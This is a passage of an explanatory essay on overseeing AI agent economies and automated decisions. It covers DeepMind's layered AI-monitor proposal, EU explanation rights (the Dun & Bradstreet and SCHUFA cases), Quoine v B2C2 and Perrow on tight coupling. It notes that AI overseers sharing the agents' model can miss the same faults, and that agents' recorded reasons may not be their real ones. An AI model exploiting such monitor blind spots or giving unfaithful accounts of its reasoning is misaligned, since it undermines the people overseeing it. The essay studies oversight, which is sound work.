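Tomašev and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, assume that people won't be able to supervise agents in real time. They propose three levels of oversight. AI overseers would watch the market and flag anything suspicious. A second automated system would freeze the flagged transactions and gather evidence. People would then decide cases that were new, complicated or especially important.

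Suppose agents make ten million agreements a day, the overseers flag one in a thousand, and the second system resolves 99 per cent of those. People would be left with 100 cases a day, which a small office could handle.

But the people in the office would not see the 9,990,000 agreements that the overseers let through. The overseers may miss harm that comes from the combined effect of agreements that each look normal. An overseer that uses the same language model as the agents may also miss the same problems they do. The people in the office could look for such failures by checking a random sample of unflagged agreements, but if they checked 1,000, they would probably miss a fault that affects one agreement in 10,000.

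A further proposal is to keep the agents' economy partly separate from the human one, for example by giving agents their own currency and controlling its exchange for ordinary money. A crash among the agents would then do less damage to the human economy. If people could limit how the agents' economy affected them, they would need to understand less of its inner workings, just as the lender could ignore how the network graded fruit. But the separation can't be complete, because an economy that never affects people would be useless to them.

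Tomašev and colleagues don't test any of this. They recommend trying it first on a small scale, such as a university campus's energy grid.

### Finding out what went wrong

Suppose ten agents exchange 500 messages while arranging a fruit sale, and the grower gets half the price the buyer had offered. An investigator with all the messages could change one, run the agents again from that point and see whether the price recovers. Language models may respond differently each time, so the investigator might repeat each test twenty times. Testing every message would then take 10,000 runs. If the mistake happened only because of two messages together, the investigator would need to test pairs of messages. There are 124,750 pairs, so testing them all would take about 2.5 million runs.

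A sensible investigator would begin with the messages that mention the price. But they may be unable to rerun the agents, because some belong to other companies or have since changed.

The record may also be unreliable. AgentCity requires each agent to publish a commitment to its record, like the one that fixed the fruit grader's weights, before anyone judges its work. The commitment doesn't prove that the agent recorded everything, and Ruan and Zhang list complete records among the assumptions their design needs. If the record includes the agent's reasons, those may not be its real reasons.

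Tomašev and colleagues name seven possible sources of a failure: a faulty language model, faulty software around it, faulty data, faulty safeguards, a malicious request from a user, an attack by another agent, and the way the agents interacted. In the last case, there may be no single agent or step to blame. According to Ruan, sixteen case studies by Shapira and colleagues (2026) found failures that came from combining language models with memory, tools and the authority to act for someone, rather than from a defect in any one model.

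For this reason, Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the law could treat a coordinated group of agents as a single entity, much as it treats a company. The grower could then claim the missing money from the group without proving which of the ten agents caused the loss.

Someone would still have to decide which agents belonged to the group and who would pay. Ten agents with ten different owners that met for one sale are not much like a company. Hodge points out that most people who use agents for payments don't declare that they own them, and that nobody checks the claims of those who do. AgentCity's rule that every agent must have a responsible person would help, even without the rest of the design.

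### Could AI-run firms outgrow human understanding?

Competition could remove people from these decisions even if everyone would prefer to keep them involved. At $20 an hour, a person's time costs 33 cents a minute, which is about the value of the average x402 payment on Base. A firm that had someone look at every such payment would have much higher costs than a rival that didn't. Ruan argues more generally that agents that are careful about safety tend to lose out because they are slower and more expensive.

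If firms keep making this choice, some may end up with agents in every role and trade with other firms like themselves. Ruan describes another 2025 paper by Tomašev and colleagues, which suggests that general intelligence may first appear as a network of specialised agents rather than one system. People would mainly direct the network and verify its work, which they can do only if the work stays in a form they can check.

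No single person understands a large company today. Shareholders and lenders rely on financial accounts, guarantees and courts, and the fruit lender's $80,000 is just as safe if software runs the farm. But most parts of today's companies have somebody who understands them. After the flash crash, investigators could at least interview traders about what they had done and why. In a firm run entirely by agents, there might be nobody to interview, and the agents' explanations might be wrong.

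Regulation could also keep careful firms from losing business to careless ones by requiring every agent to register and pass the same checks. Tomašev and colleagues mention the possibility of outlawing deals with unregistered agents. They also recognise that no single company or government controls how closely the agents' economy is tied to the human one. A country with looser rules might attract the business.

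For now, there is little sign of such firms in the payment data. Hodge estimates that the agents he could identify on x402 move only $5,000 to $11,000 a month. Agents may be doing much more through ordinary bank accounts and company software, where outsiders can't count it.

Checking contracts also becomes cheaper when agents reuse them. If proving that a template is safe costs $50,000 and agents use it a million times, the proof adds five cents to each contract. If they write a new contract for every deal, each one needs its own proof, and nobody will pay for a proof for a sale worth 32 cents.

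## What must people be told about an automated decision, and does it help them?

A proof that a template is safe protects people before a contract runs. People who have already been turned down by a program usually want to know why, and European Union law gives some of them a right to an explanation.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile phone company refused to give a customer, identified in court records as CK, a €10-a-month contract. It relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

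CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The firm had told her a score and said that it had given certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting". It argued that it could withhold the rest as a trade secret. An Austrian court rejected that argument in October 2019. But when CK tried to enforce the decision, the city council of Vienna ruled that the firm had done enough, although it had sent her nothing new.

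CK went back to court. By then there were signs that the firm had given her false information. The score it had sent her suggested very good credit, but the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not afford €10 a month.

The Vienna Administrative Court asked an expert what the firm should disclose. The expert's list included the personal data the firm had used, the formula, the value it had given CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different facts received the same value. The expert also wanted the scores the firm had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check all this. The Vienna court then asked the EU's highest court how much of this information the firm had to disclose under European law.

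### What counts as an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or that the person has explicitly agreed to. In those two cases, the person can still give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. The GDPR also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

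In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR's right to "meaningful information" about the logic of an automated decision is a right to an explanation. The firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, briefly and in plain language, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. The Court compared translations of "meaningful" and decided that their meanings complement one another. The Dutch word means "useful" and the Romanian one "relevant", while the German and English words can mean either that the information is intelligible or that it has some value. The Court's main argument was that the right is meant to help people contest decisions, which they can't do effectively without knowing the reasons.

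A complex formula is therefore not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step, such as a full trace of the fruit network.

The Court added that a complicated computation doesn't excuse a firm from explaining it. But Wolfram thinks a well-optimised network may have no explanation people can follow. If he is right about a particular network, its operator may be unable to use it lawfully for decisions of this kind, and might have to choose a simpler model.

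But the Court also suggested an easier way to comply. It said the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the firm to tell CK how much a change in her data would have changed the result. For example, the firm might tell her that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two more years. A firm can produce this explanation for any network without interpreting the weights, by changing the data and running the network again, as in the one-change test from the fruit example.

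### Secrets go to a judge

Dun & Bradstreet can't withhold an explanation just because it has a trade secret. If a firm believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or somebody else's personal data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied people access when it would reveal a business secret. The Court held that the GDPR rules this out, because a national law can't decide in advance what an authority or court must weigh case by case.

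In 2019, Rashida Richardson complained to the US Senate that companies were using trade secrecy to resist inspection. The Court's ruling partly addresses that complaint, but only in Europe and only for decisions about individuals. In *CJEU decision on algorithmic transparency and secret protection (CJEU C-203/22)*, the lawyers Barbera and D'Ottavio note that the Court gave no criteria for weighing transparency against secrecy. They expect requests to become slower and more expensive.

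It is also still hard for CK to check whether an explanation is true. The Court said that if the assessment behind the refusal differed from the one Dun & Bradstreet sent her, the firm must explain how it reached the real one. But the expert's best check was to compare her score with other people's, and their scores are their personal data. A judge might see them while CK sees only a summary. A zero-knowledge proof could help, though the judgment doesn't require anything like it. The firm could commit to its model, then prove that the model rejects CK's data and would accept the altered data.

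### When one firm scores and another refuses

Dun & Bradstreet only supplied CK's score, and the phone company turned her down. According to Barbera and D'Ottavio, the Court had dealt with this arrangement in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract.

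Barbera and D'Ottavio note that the status of a score then depends on how each client uses it. A bank that rejects everyone below 50 draws strongly on the score, while a bank that treats it as one of ten considerations may not. The agency could therefore owe an explanation to the first bank's customers but not to the second's, even when their scores are the same.

The fruit contracts would easily meet this part of the test, since contract A follows the network's grade automatically. But the GDPR protects only people, so a grower that is a company has no such right. The GDPR's definition of profiling mentions evaluating a person's work or economic situation. A farmer who sells under their own name could argue that the grade does this, but a court might well decide that it evaluates only the apples.

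### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 86*, gives people a second right to an explanation. It applies when someone makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask whoever used the system to explain its role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

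The Act's rule is broader than the GDPR's in that it also covers decisions a human made with the help of an AI system. Unlike the GDPR's, though, it applies only to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services but not grading fruit.

It is unclear when the right begins. The AI Act was due to apply generally from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that, the EU passed an amending law, the AI Omnibus, which postponed the rules for most high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 because, according to its preamble, technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

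Article 86 is not among the exceptions in the amended list of dates, as Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces it, so the right appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. However, Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are among those postponed. A company could argue that until these rules apply, no system is officially high-risk and nobody can use the right. Someone who asks for an explanation before December 2027 may have to persuade a court otherwise.

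### A duty to build in a stop

Article 36 of the EU's Data Act takes a different approach by setting requirements for smart contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements. According to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus proposal*, the contracts must have access controls and a safe way to stop or interrupt them, the code and transaction data must be archived, and the program must be consistent with the agreement it carries out. These duties fall on whoever sells an application that uses smart contracts, or deploys such contracts for others.

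None of this requires anyone to provide an explanation. But an archive would give an investigator records to examine, and a stop function could limit the damage before anyone understood the cause. A five-second pause did this in 2010, when it ended the worst of the flash crash.

A stop function can also break a guarantee. The proof that the fruit lender always receives $80,000 relied on a list of permitted steps. Suppose someone can stop contract A and return the buyer's money before the grade arrives. The lender has received nothing by then, and the $60,000 that the sale was certain to pay is gone. Contract C covers only $20,000. The lender would need a new proof, or a rule that keeps the buyer's money in place during a stop.

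The requirements may not last, because the European Commission has proposed removing them in the Digital Omnibus, a separate package from the AI Omnibus. The Council of the European Union's 2026 draft, *Digital Omnibus*, is still a proposal, and Euronews' *Imperfect AI Omnibus arrives, all eyes turn to Digital Omnibus* (2026) reported in May that attention was only then turning to it. Article 36 stands until the Parliament and the Council agree to remove it. In any case, it doesn't cover contracts like those for the fruit, which share no data.

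### What did the programmer know?

When two programs make a contract, there may be no person who made a decision and could explain it. Singapore's highest court faced this problem in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with an automated program. According to RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* (2021), a serious error in Quoine's software gave B2C2 a windfall profit. Quoine then reversed the trades without B2C2's consent, and B2C2 sued.

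Quoine relied on the law of unilateral mistake, which sometimes lets a party escape a contract if it was mistaken about something fundamental and the other side knew. But the traders whose orders were filled at the wrong prices had not discussed anything with B2C2. Programs had made the trades automatically, and programs of this kind have no knowledge of whether anyone is mistaken.

According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*, the court therefore asked whether B2C2's programmer knew, or should have known, that an offer "would only ever be accepted by a party operating under a mistake", and had acted to take advantage of that.

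Suppose a program offers apples for $1,000 a crate when the usual price is $10. The sale may not stand if the programmer wanted to profit from buyers whose software had failed, but it probably will if the programmer wanted to avoid selling too cheaply during a shortage. Quimbee's *B2C2 Ltd. v. Quoine Pte. Ltd* describes a motive of the second kind. Maxime Boonen, who owned B2C2 and wrote its program, had included extreme "deep prices" to protect the firm in uncertain market conditions.

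A majority of the judges upheld Quoine's liability for reversing the trades (Fountain Court Chambers, *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal*, 2020). An operator that is technically able to undo a strange result may therefore have no legal right to do so, which matters for any contract with a built-in stop.

The judges were considering deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. The programmer's intentions are a reasonable guide to why such a program made an offer, but a poor guide to why an AI agent based on a language model made one. The people who trained the model have never heard of the grower, and the grower who uses it may not have foreseen the offers it would make.

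The trial court considered only what Boonen knew when he wrote the program, but the Court of Appeal also considered anything the programmer learned before the contract was made. If a court applied this rule to a grower who watched an agent exploit a buyer's obvious error and let it continue, the grower might lose the profit. A grower who never looked would be safer, unless the court decided that they should have known. The test could therefore reward people for paying less attention to their agents.

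### When the result comes from several contracts

These rules work best when one firm makes a decision, or when two parties make one contract. The SCHUFA judgment extends the GDPR by one step, from the company that refuses credit to the company that supplies the score, but a cascade of contracts can have many more steps.

In the example of the ten growers, suppose six shipments get the low grade and the insurance reserve pays claims in the order they arrive. The reserve runs out after five claims, so the sixth lender receives nothing. Even if all the lenders and growers were private individuals, it would be hard to say what the sixth lender should be told.

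One correct explanation is that this lender would have lost nothing if its own grower's fruit had been graded "Fancy". It would also have lost nothing if any one of the other five low grades had been "Fancy", because that would have left $20,000 in the reserve. The lender would also have been paid if its claim had arrived earlier. So there are at least seven correct explanations, and five of them involve other people's fruit. Under the Court's procedure for personal data, a judge could at least see those grades.

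No firm has a clear duty to assemble the answer, either. The oracle's operator can explain how one grade would have changed, and the insurer can explain the order of payment. If Article 86 applied, each user of an AI system would explain only its own decision. The *Quoine* test is no better suited to this case, since the programmers may all have been honest and unaware that the others were using the same grader.

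### Getting an explanation, and using it

CK's case suggests that a right to an explanation can be of little practical help. More than five years passed between the Austrian court's decision in her favour and the European judgment, in which time monthly payments of €10 would have come to €640. The case then had to go back to Vienna, because the Court of Justice interprets the law and leaves the national court to decide the dispute (press release *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The judgment may still help others, if firms would rather explain their decisions at once than spend years in court.

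An explanation of the kind the Court suggested can also mislead without being false. The tiny fruit network from earlier failed apples with a brownness of 0.3 and a shine of 0.4. Two single changes would have reversed this:

| What changes | Value in the photograph | Value needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Brownness | 0.30 | below about 0.283 |
| Shine | 0.40 | above about 0.433 |

The grower will throw away some apples if the operator mentions only brownness, but may buy a brighter lamp if it mentions only shine. An operator that took the photographs in a dim shed has an obvious reason to mention only brownness. Real decisions offer far more choice. With twenty facts about a person, a firm could report any of twenty single changes or 190 pairs, and the judgment doesn't specify which it should report.

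The most useful change to report also depends on what the person wants to do. The expert in CK's case mentioned date of birth, address and sex as examples of data the firm might have used. A woman who learns that she would have been approved if she were a man can't use this to get a phone next month, but she has strong grounds for a complaint. Someone who learns that an unpaid bill made the difference may have no grounds for a complaint, but can pay the bill. Even then, paying it may not help if the firm has changed its model by the next application.

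### Can reasons make a reviewer too trusting?

The GDPR's right to human intervention assumes that the human reviewer can recognise a bad decision. Giving the reviewer the system's reasons might help, but it might also make a wrong decision more convincing. When people accept a system's output even though it is wrong, researchers call it over-reliance.

Here is how this could happen with fruit. A reviewer checks 100 grades, of which 90 are right, first without the network's reasons and then, with a similar batch, with them. The figures are invented:

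| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Right grades that the reviewer accepts | 85 of 90 | 89 of 90 |
| Wrong grades that the reviewer accepts | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Final grades that are right | 91 | 91 |

When given reasons, the reviewer agrees with the network 97 times instead of 89 and may well feel better informed, but the final grades are no more accurate. Growers whose fruit the network graded wrongly are worse off, because the reviewer now corrects two of its ten mistakes instead of six.

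An experiment would miss this if it measured only whether reviewers found the reasons helpful, or only how often they agreed with the network. A useful experiment has to include wrong decisions and a comparison group that sees no reasons. It should also measure how well reviewers do without the network. If they would have got 93 grades right on their own, adding the network makes the results worse, with or without reasons.

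A reviewer who can predict most grades with a simple rule about brown patches may still fail to notice when a photograph is too dark. Knowing the rule could even make the reviewer less likely to check the lamp, because the grade is the one the reviewer expected.

### A plain-language version of the contract

Besides an explanation of a single decision, people may want an explanation of the contract itself before they sign it. Many of them can't read code, but a language model can write them a summary in seconds.

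A summary of the cupcake machine from the Ethereum documentation might read, "Each cupcake costs one ether, and you can't buy more than the machine has left." This leaves out that the machine accepts overpayment and gives no change, and someone who reads only the summary has no way to notice the omission.

The obvious way to test a summary is to ask its readers what the contract will do. For example, they could be asked how much they will get back if they send three ether for one cupcake. They will probably say two, but the contract refunds nothing. Asking them whether the summary was clear would produce a good score and hide this misunderstanding. Questions about what the contract will do could also go to people who have read the code, and to both lawyers and programmers, because a lawyer who can't read the code may still think to ask about refunds when a programmer who can read it doesn't.

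Software can do part of this checking. Someone can turn each sentence of the summary into a test and run it on a copy of the blockchain, for example by sending three ether and checking whether two come back. The test would expose the error whether a person or an AI system wrote the summary. Omissions are harder to catch. For example, the machine's owner has no way to withdraw the ether, but a sentence about the price of cupcakes would not lead anyone to test that.

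If the summary and the code disagree, the parties also need to know which one counts. The Data Act requires a smart contract to be consistent with the agreement it carries out, which gives the agreement's wording some legal weight, at least for data sharing. In other contracts, the parties could agree in advance that the plain-language version prevails. But the code would still run first, and whoever lost money would have to recover it afterwards.

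## What would partial understanding require?

A plain-language summary of a contract can disagree with the contract itself. Wolfram would rather write the contract once, in a language exact enough for a computer to run and close enough to ordinary thought for a person to read. He wants people to be able to say what they want and read what they have agreed to, though he doesn't expect this to let anyone foresee everything that AI systems' agreements will do.

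### Words that a computer can run

Traditional programming languages have terms for things inside a computer, such as variables and functions. A *computational language*, in Wolfram's sense, also has exact terms for things in the world. In 2016 Wolfram gave the example "you should eat a banana". His Wolfram Language had a definition of "banana" but none for "you", "should" or "eat". To add "eat", a designer would pick one standard meaning, such as a person or animal taking in food, and ignore the rest. Wolfram accepts that this loses the nuance of ordinary language, but thinks a contract is better without that nuance.

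People can also add new terms. Wolfram points out that before the word "table" existed, people had to describe a flat surface with legs. Once they had the word, they could think in terms of tables and build things around them. People could also name the quantities that neural networks respond to. The tiny fruit network computed twice the brownness minus the shine, which has no English name. If growers and buyers dealt with this quantity every day, they might start calling it "dullness" and learn to judge it by eye.

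Once a contract is in this form, people can simulate it with many inputs to look for bias or rare faults. The results depend on what they assume about the inputs. Suppose someone simulates 1,000 seasons for the ten growers who share an insurance reserve, giving each shipment an independent one-in-ten chance of a low grade. The chance that the reserve runs out in at least one season is only about 14 per cent. If all ten shipments always get the same grade, the reserve runs out in about 100 of the 1,000 seasons. The person running the simulation can't tell from the contracts which assumption is right.

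In his July 2026 essay, Wolfram also called seeing inside a program the most important practical defence against bugs. That is easy with a cellular automaton, whose whole history fits in one picture. In most software, one part is hard to run separately because it depends on stored values that other parts keep changing. He recommends a language in which even small fragments run on their own. A grower could then run just the clause that turns a grade into a price.

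A well-designed language, he says, packs most of the computational irreducibility into its basic terms, so the rest of the program is short and readable. But the difficulty remains in those terms, as with the word "Fancy" in the fruit contract.

### An AI constitution and its patches

In *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, Wolfram (2023) imagines a huge network of computational contracts running under an "AI constitution". The constitution would supply general rules that people don't think to state, such as that an AI system sent out for cookies mustn't steal them. Wolfram would write it in a computational language, but he expects some of its terms to be fuzzy, with neural networks filling in their meaning from examples. Those terms could be as hard to explain as the fruit grade.

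It is hard to give a word like "fair" a fixed definition. If the insurance reserve can't cover every claim, the insurer can split it equally or pay claims in the order they arrive. A computational language can state both rules exactly, but labelling one of them "Fair" won't persuade the lender who prefers the other. Wolfram conceded in *Stephen Wolfram Q&A* (2018) that even defining "nice to humans" is "really complicated". In 2016, he had written that anyone who wants AI systems to maximise happiness must first choose between the mean, the median and other measures, and that this choice can't be made mathematically.

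A vague term can also be useful. The phrase "reasonable efforts" lets a judge consider circumstances that neither party foresaw. Asked about the limitations of smart contracts in another entry of *Stephen Wolfram Q&A*, Wolfram answered, "You lose wiggle room". He compared asking why a smart contract did something to asking why a tornado turned left.

Wolfram expects that people will always need to patch an AI constitution. That alone is not a strong objection, since human laws keep needing amendment too. But in 2023 he pointed out that somebody has to recognise when a patch is needed. If AI systems run everything according to the constitution, they have no basis for treating a result that follows from it as a mistake. People would have to notice the problem and still have the power to change the rules.

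Wolfram also sells the language he recommends. In 2019 he said that it was basically the only full computational language, and his evidence for its benefits is largely his own experience over several decades. That experience is some evidence, but an independent test would be better. Researchers could give people the same contract in Wolfram Language, in another programming language and in English, and ask them what it would do in ten situations. If the parties rely on one company's definitions, they should specify which version of the language applies, so that an update can't change what they agreed to.

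### When a simplified picture is enough

Even if the contracts were written in a readable language, nobody could keep thousands of linked contracts in mind at once. People would have to rely on simplified accounts that leave most of the system out and get some of it wrong. Philosophers of science have studied how such accounts can still help.

In *Models in Scientific Understanding*, Elgin says that understanding a topic means holding a connected set of commitments that is grounded in fact, responds to evidence, and lets a person draw useful conclusions and perhaps act on them. Not every commitment has to be true. In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, Elgin (2022) adds that a model should leave some things out, because too much information hides the patterns people are looking for.

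The ideal gas law is a standard example. It relates the pressure *P*, volume *V*, amount *n* and temperature *T* of a gas by the formula

*PV* = *nRT*,

where *R* is a constant. The formula lets us work out, for example, that halving the volume at a fixed temperature doubles the pressure. It assumes that gas molecules don't interact, which is false. But at low pressure and high temperature their interactions hardly affect the result, and physicists know when they have to switch to a more complicated formula.

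*Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) uses this example to defend methods that explain a neural network with a second, simpler model. Critics say such methods only produce rationalisations, because the simpler model works differently from the network and sometimes gives a different answer. Fleisher replies that the gas law differs from a real gas in both ways, yet students who learn the law understand gases better.

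Philosophers disagree about whether the false assumptions are themselves part of understanding. *Partial truth versus felicitous falsehoods* argues that they are useful only as tools for reaching it. For the parties to a contract, this question matters less than which false assumptions are harmless.

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, contrasts the gas law with a model of nitrogen pollution that a Dutch government institute built in 2021. To save computation, the institute assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. As a result, the model overstated how much farms polluted and understated how much highways did. Sullivan applies an account of simplification on which a good model distorts only what makes no difference to the result. She argues that two leading kinds of AI explanation often fail this test. One of them, the kind the Court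 of Justice suggested for the Austrian phone customer, tells people what they would have to change to get a different decision.

The same problem could affect the rule that fruit is "not Fancy" if more than 5 per cent of its surface is brown. The rule matched the network on 980 of 1,000 shipments, so it is 98 per cent accurate wherever the 20 exceptions fall. If they are scattered among all the growers, the rule is a useful guide for everyone. But if they all come from one valley that sent 40 shipments, the rule is wrong half the time for growers there and never wrong for anyone else. Growers therefore need to know where the rule fails as well as how often, and somebody has to pay for the extra tests to find out.

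### Keeping failures apart

A lender can ignore the other nine growers only if their bad luck can't affect the loan. The Yale sociologist Charles Perrow reached a similar conclusion by studying industrial accidents, starting with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) explains that complexity and tight coupling are dangerous in combination. Complexity lets parts of a system interact in ways that no designer expected and no operator can follow, and tight coupling lets a failure spread before anyone can stop it.

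Perrow recommends building such systems from modules, so that a failure in one doesn't make the others fail. Engineers can also test each module separately. For the fruit loans, this would mean setting aside $20,000 for each lender instead of sharing $100,000 among ten. Each lender would again have two cases to check. But the insurer would have to hold $200,000. If it could earn 5 per cent a year by investing the extra $100,000 elsewhere, separation would cost $5,000 a year, or $500 for each lender.

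Common rules can also make a system easier to understand. In Wolfram's traffic example, cars with enough computing power could weave around one another on both sides of the road, and might get everyone home sooner. But people need a rule about which side to drive on if they are to take part. A rule against naked credit default swaps would similarly simplify a network of debts.

Adding safeguards is different from separating the parts. Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that extra warnings and safety devices make a system more complex and can create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. A second insurer backing the fruit reserve would similarly add another contract to check, and the insurer might already be covering other losses caused by the same neural network.

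Separation is also hard to maintain when people can make money by ending it. After the Great Depression, the United States made banks separate their commercial and investment business, but in 1999 it allowed firms to combine them again. Perrow thinks the increasingly complex and tightly coupled financial system let failures spread in 2008, but he argued in *The meltdown was not an accident* (2010) that complexity did not cause the crisis, because key people knew what risks they were taking. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Innovating Our Way to a Meltdown*, by contrast, calls the crisis a "systems accident" in which the side effects of financial innovations interacted.

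If Perrow is right, better understanding alone would not have prevented the crisis. An insurer may know that its reserve covers only half of the possible claims and keep selling insurance because the premiums are good.

### Figures that keep their meaning

A regulator responsible for thousands of contracts can't read them all and has to rely on a few figures. Wolfram expects people to observe AI systems much as they observe a gas, by measuring overall features and ignoring the details. But a figure that is informative on an ordinary day may mislead in a crisis. In the flash crash, high trading volume no longer meant there were many willing buyers. The experiments with cellular automata also showed that people can't pick just any summary and expect it to work.

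For the fruit loans, a useful figure would be the reserve divided by the total claims if one network gave every shipment the low grade. With a shared reserve, this is $100,000 / $200,000 = 0.5. A value below 1 means the reserve wouldn't cover all the claims. People can calculate this figure without knowing how the network works.

The figure doesn't show which lenders would bear the loss. The insurer could also manipulate it. If the regulator demanded a ratio of 1, the insurer could arrange for a second network to grade five of the ten shipments. Each network could then cause only $100,000 in claims, and the ratio would be 1 without any addition to the reserve. But if both networks had been trained on the same photographs, they might well make the same mistakes in the same season, so the regulator would need to test how often they go wrong together.

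### Records, and time to use them

To find out why a shipment got a low grade, an investigator needs the photographs, the exact version of the network and the instructions for running it. To explain who lost money, the investigator also needs the order of the claims and the amount in the reserve before each one. With all this, the investigator can change one thing at a time and rerun the contracts. A blockchain would preserve the payments and their order, but somebody would have to keep the photographs and the network separately.

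This takes very little storage for ten shipments a season, but content ranking would need far more. X's system considers about 1,700 posts each time it builds a feed. If it stored 256 numbers for each post, as in the small demonstration model, at four bytes per number, it would need about 1.7 megabytes per feed. A platform that builds a billion feeds a day would need 1.7 million gigabytes of new storage daily. It could keep a random sample instead, but the sample wouldn't include the feeds of most users who complained. Detailed records of what people saw are also sensitive, so keeping fewer has some advantages.

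Records help only if there is still time to act on them. Contract A could hold the sale money for two days after the grade, so the grower could call in an independent inspector before anyone is paid. Holding the money is much simpler than recovering it after it has passed through three contracts. In Perrow's terms, the delay loosens the coupling. At 5 per cent interest, holding $100,000 for two days costs about $27.

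The length of a pause has to suit the work people will do in it. Five seconds was enough to steady the market in 2010, but no inspector could reach a packing shed in that time. Two days would be far too long for an AI agent buying a 32-cent weather report, and a refund makes more sense in that case.

People could also abuse a power to pause. A buyer who no longer wants the fruit might dispute the grade just to delay payment. The contract could require whoever asks for an inspection to pay for it if the grade turns out to be right, although that might discourage a poor grower with a good case. It would also have to specify who can extend the pause and what happens to the loan in the meantime, because a lender with debts of its own may not be able to wait.

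### Markets and minds that nobody can explain

Societies already live with many things that nobody fully understands. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, argues in Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"* that neural networks, like markets and brains, are *emergent orders*, meaning organised systems that nobody designed as a whole. He expects engineers to make neural networks fairly predictable, but thinks regulations demanding perfect explainability "are unlikely to age well".

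In *The limits of explainability*, Joi Ito writes that an expert skier can't explain what she does, and that nobody can learn to ski just by reading instructions. He thinks words often convey only a summary of what a person knows.

These comparisons are a good argument against demanding a complete explanation. A buyer can trust an experienced fruit inspector without understanding how her brain works. But people rely on much more than explanations when they deal with one another. Ito cites research suggesting that babies start to work out other people's goals at around ten months. An experienced buyer may notice that an inspector is tired or evasive, whereas a network's one-word grade looks the same whether it is right or wrong. Wolfram observes that people have had a very long time to adapt to nature but not to AI.

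He also thinks people take some comfort in having other people in charge, because those people will feel the effects if things go wrong. An inspector who grades carelessly may lose her job. A network loses nothing when it grades carelessly, so a law or contract has to give its operator an incentive to prevent mistakes by making the operator pay for them.

Ten inspectors will probably make different mistakes, so their errors partly cancel out, unlike those of ten copies of one network.

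In other respects, a network is easier to supervise than a person, because researchers can measure everything inside it and repeat a test as often as they like.

Governments regulate markets without a complete theory of how they work. They require companies to publish accounts and banks to hold reserves, let exchanges halt trading, and provide courts. Markets still have crises despite these measures, which are much like the ones the fruit contracts need. People who think AI systems can be governed like markets therefore have good reason to want such measures, but not to expect too much from them.

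### Who needs to know what about the fruit?

Fleisher treats understanding as relative to the people who have a stake in a system: its developers, those who put it to use and, most importantly, those affected by its decisions. The people involved in the fruit trade have different questions, so they can leave out different things:

| Person | Needs to know | Can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Grower | The main reason for the grade, whether a test supports it, and how to get a second inspection before the money moves | How the insurance reserve works |
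| Lender | The least the sale can pay, whether $20,000 is set aside for this loan, and the latest date of payment | What makes fruit "Fancy" |
| Auditor | Whether the code meets the lender's specification, whether the oracle ran the agreed network, and which kinds of fruit or photograph it gets wrong | Whether the loan was a sensible investment |
| Regulator | Which networks and reserves many contracts share, how much people could lose if one failed, and who can order a pause | The code of each contract |

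Each of them can meet Elgin's standard for their own question. The lender's knowledge is grounded in the terms of the contracts, and would change if an auditor found that other lenders could draw on the same money. The lender can also act on it by refusing to lend until the insurer sets the money aside.

They also depend on one another. The lender needs an auditor to tell whether the code matches the specification. An auditor who checks one sale relies on the regulator to spot a network that many sales share, perhaps by using a public map like AgentCity's.

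Dividing the work this way can leave gaps. The auditor may test the network on well-lit photographs and assume that the packing shed's photographs will be well lit too. The grower may assume that the auditor has checked the lighting. If the lamp fails, good fruit gets the low grade even though everyone has done their job. The parties need to assign responsibility in advance for the lamp and anything else taken for granted in the contracts, though they can't be sure they have listed everything.

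The grower, the lender, the auditor and the regulator will not fully know why the network draws the line between "Fancy" and "not Fancy" exactly where it does, or how it will grade a new variety of apple until somebody tries it. They also may not know who else is relying on the grade. Once the oracle has put it on a public blockchain, a stranger can write a contract that pays out on the result. Someone who stands to win $1 million if the fruit is "not Fancy" has a good reason to break the lamp, and all four may learn of the bet only afterwards.
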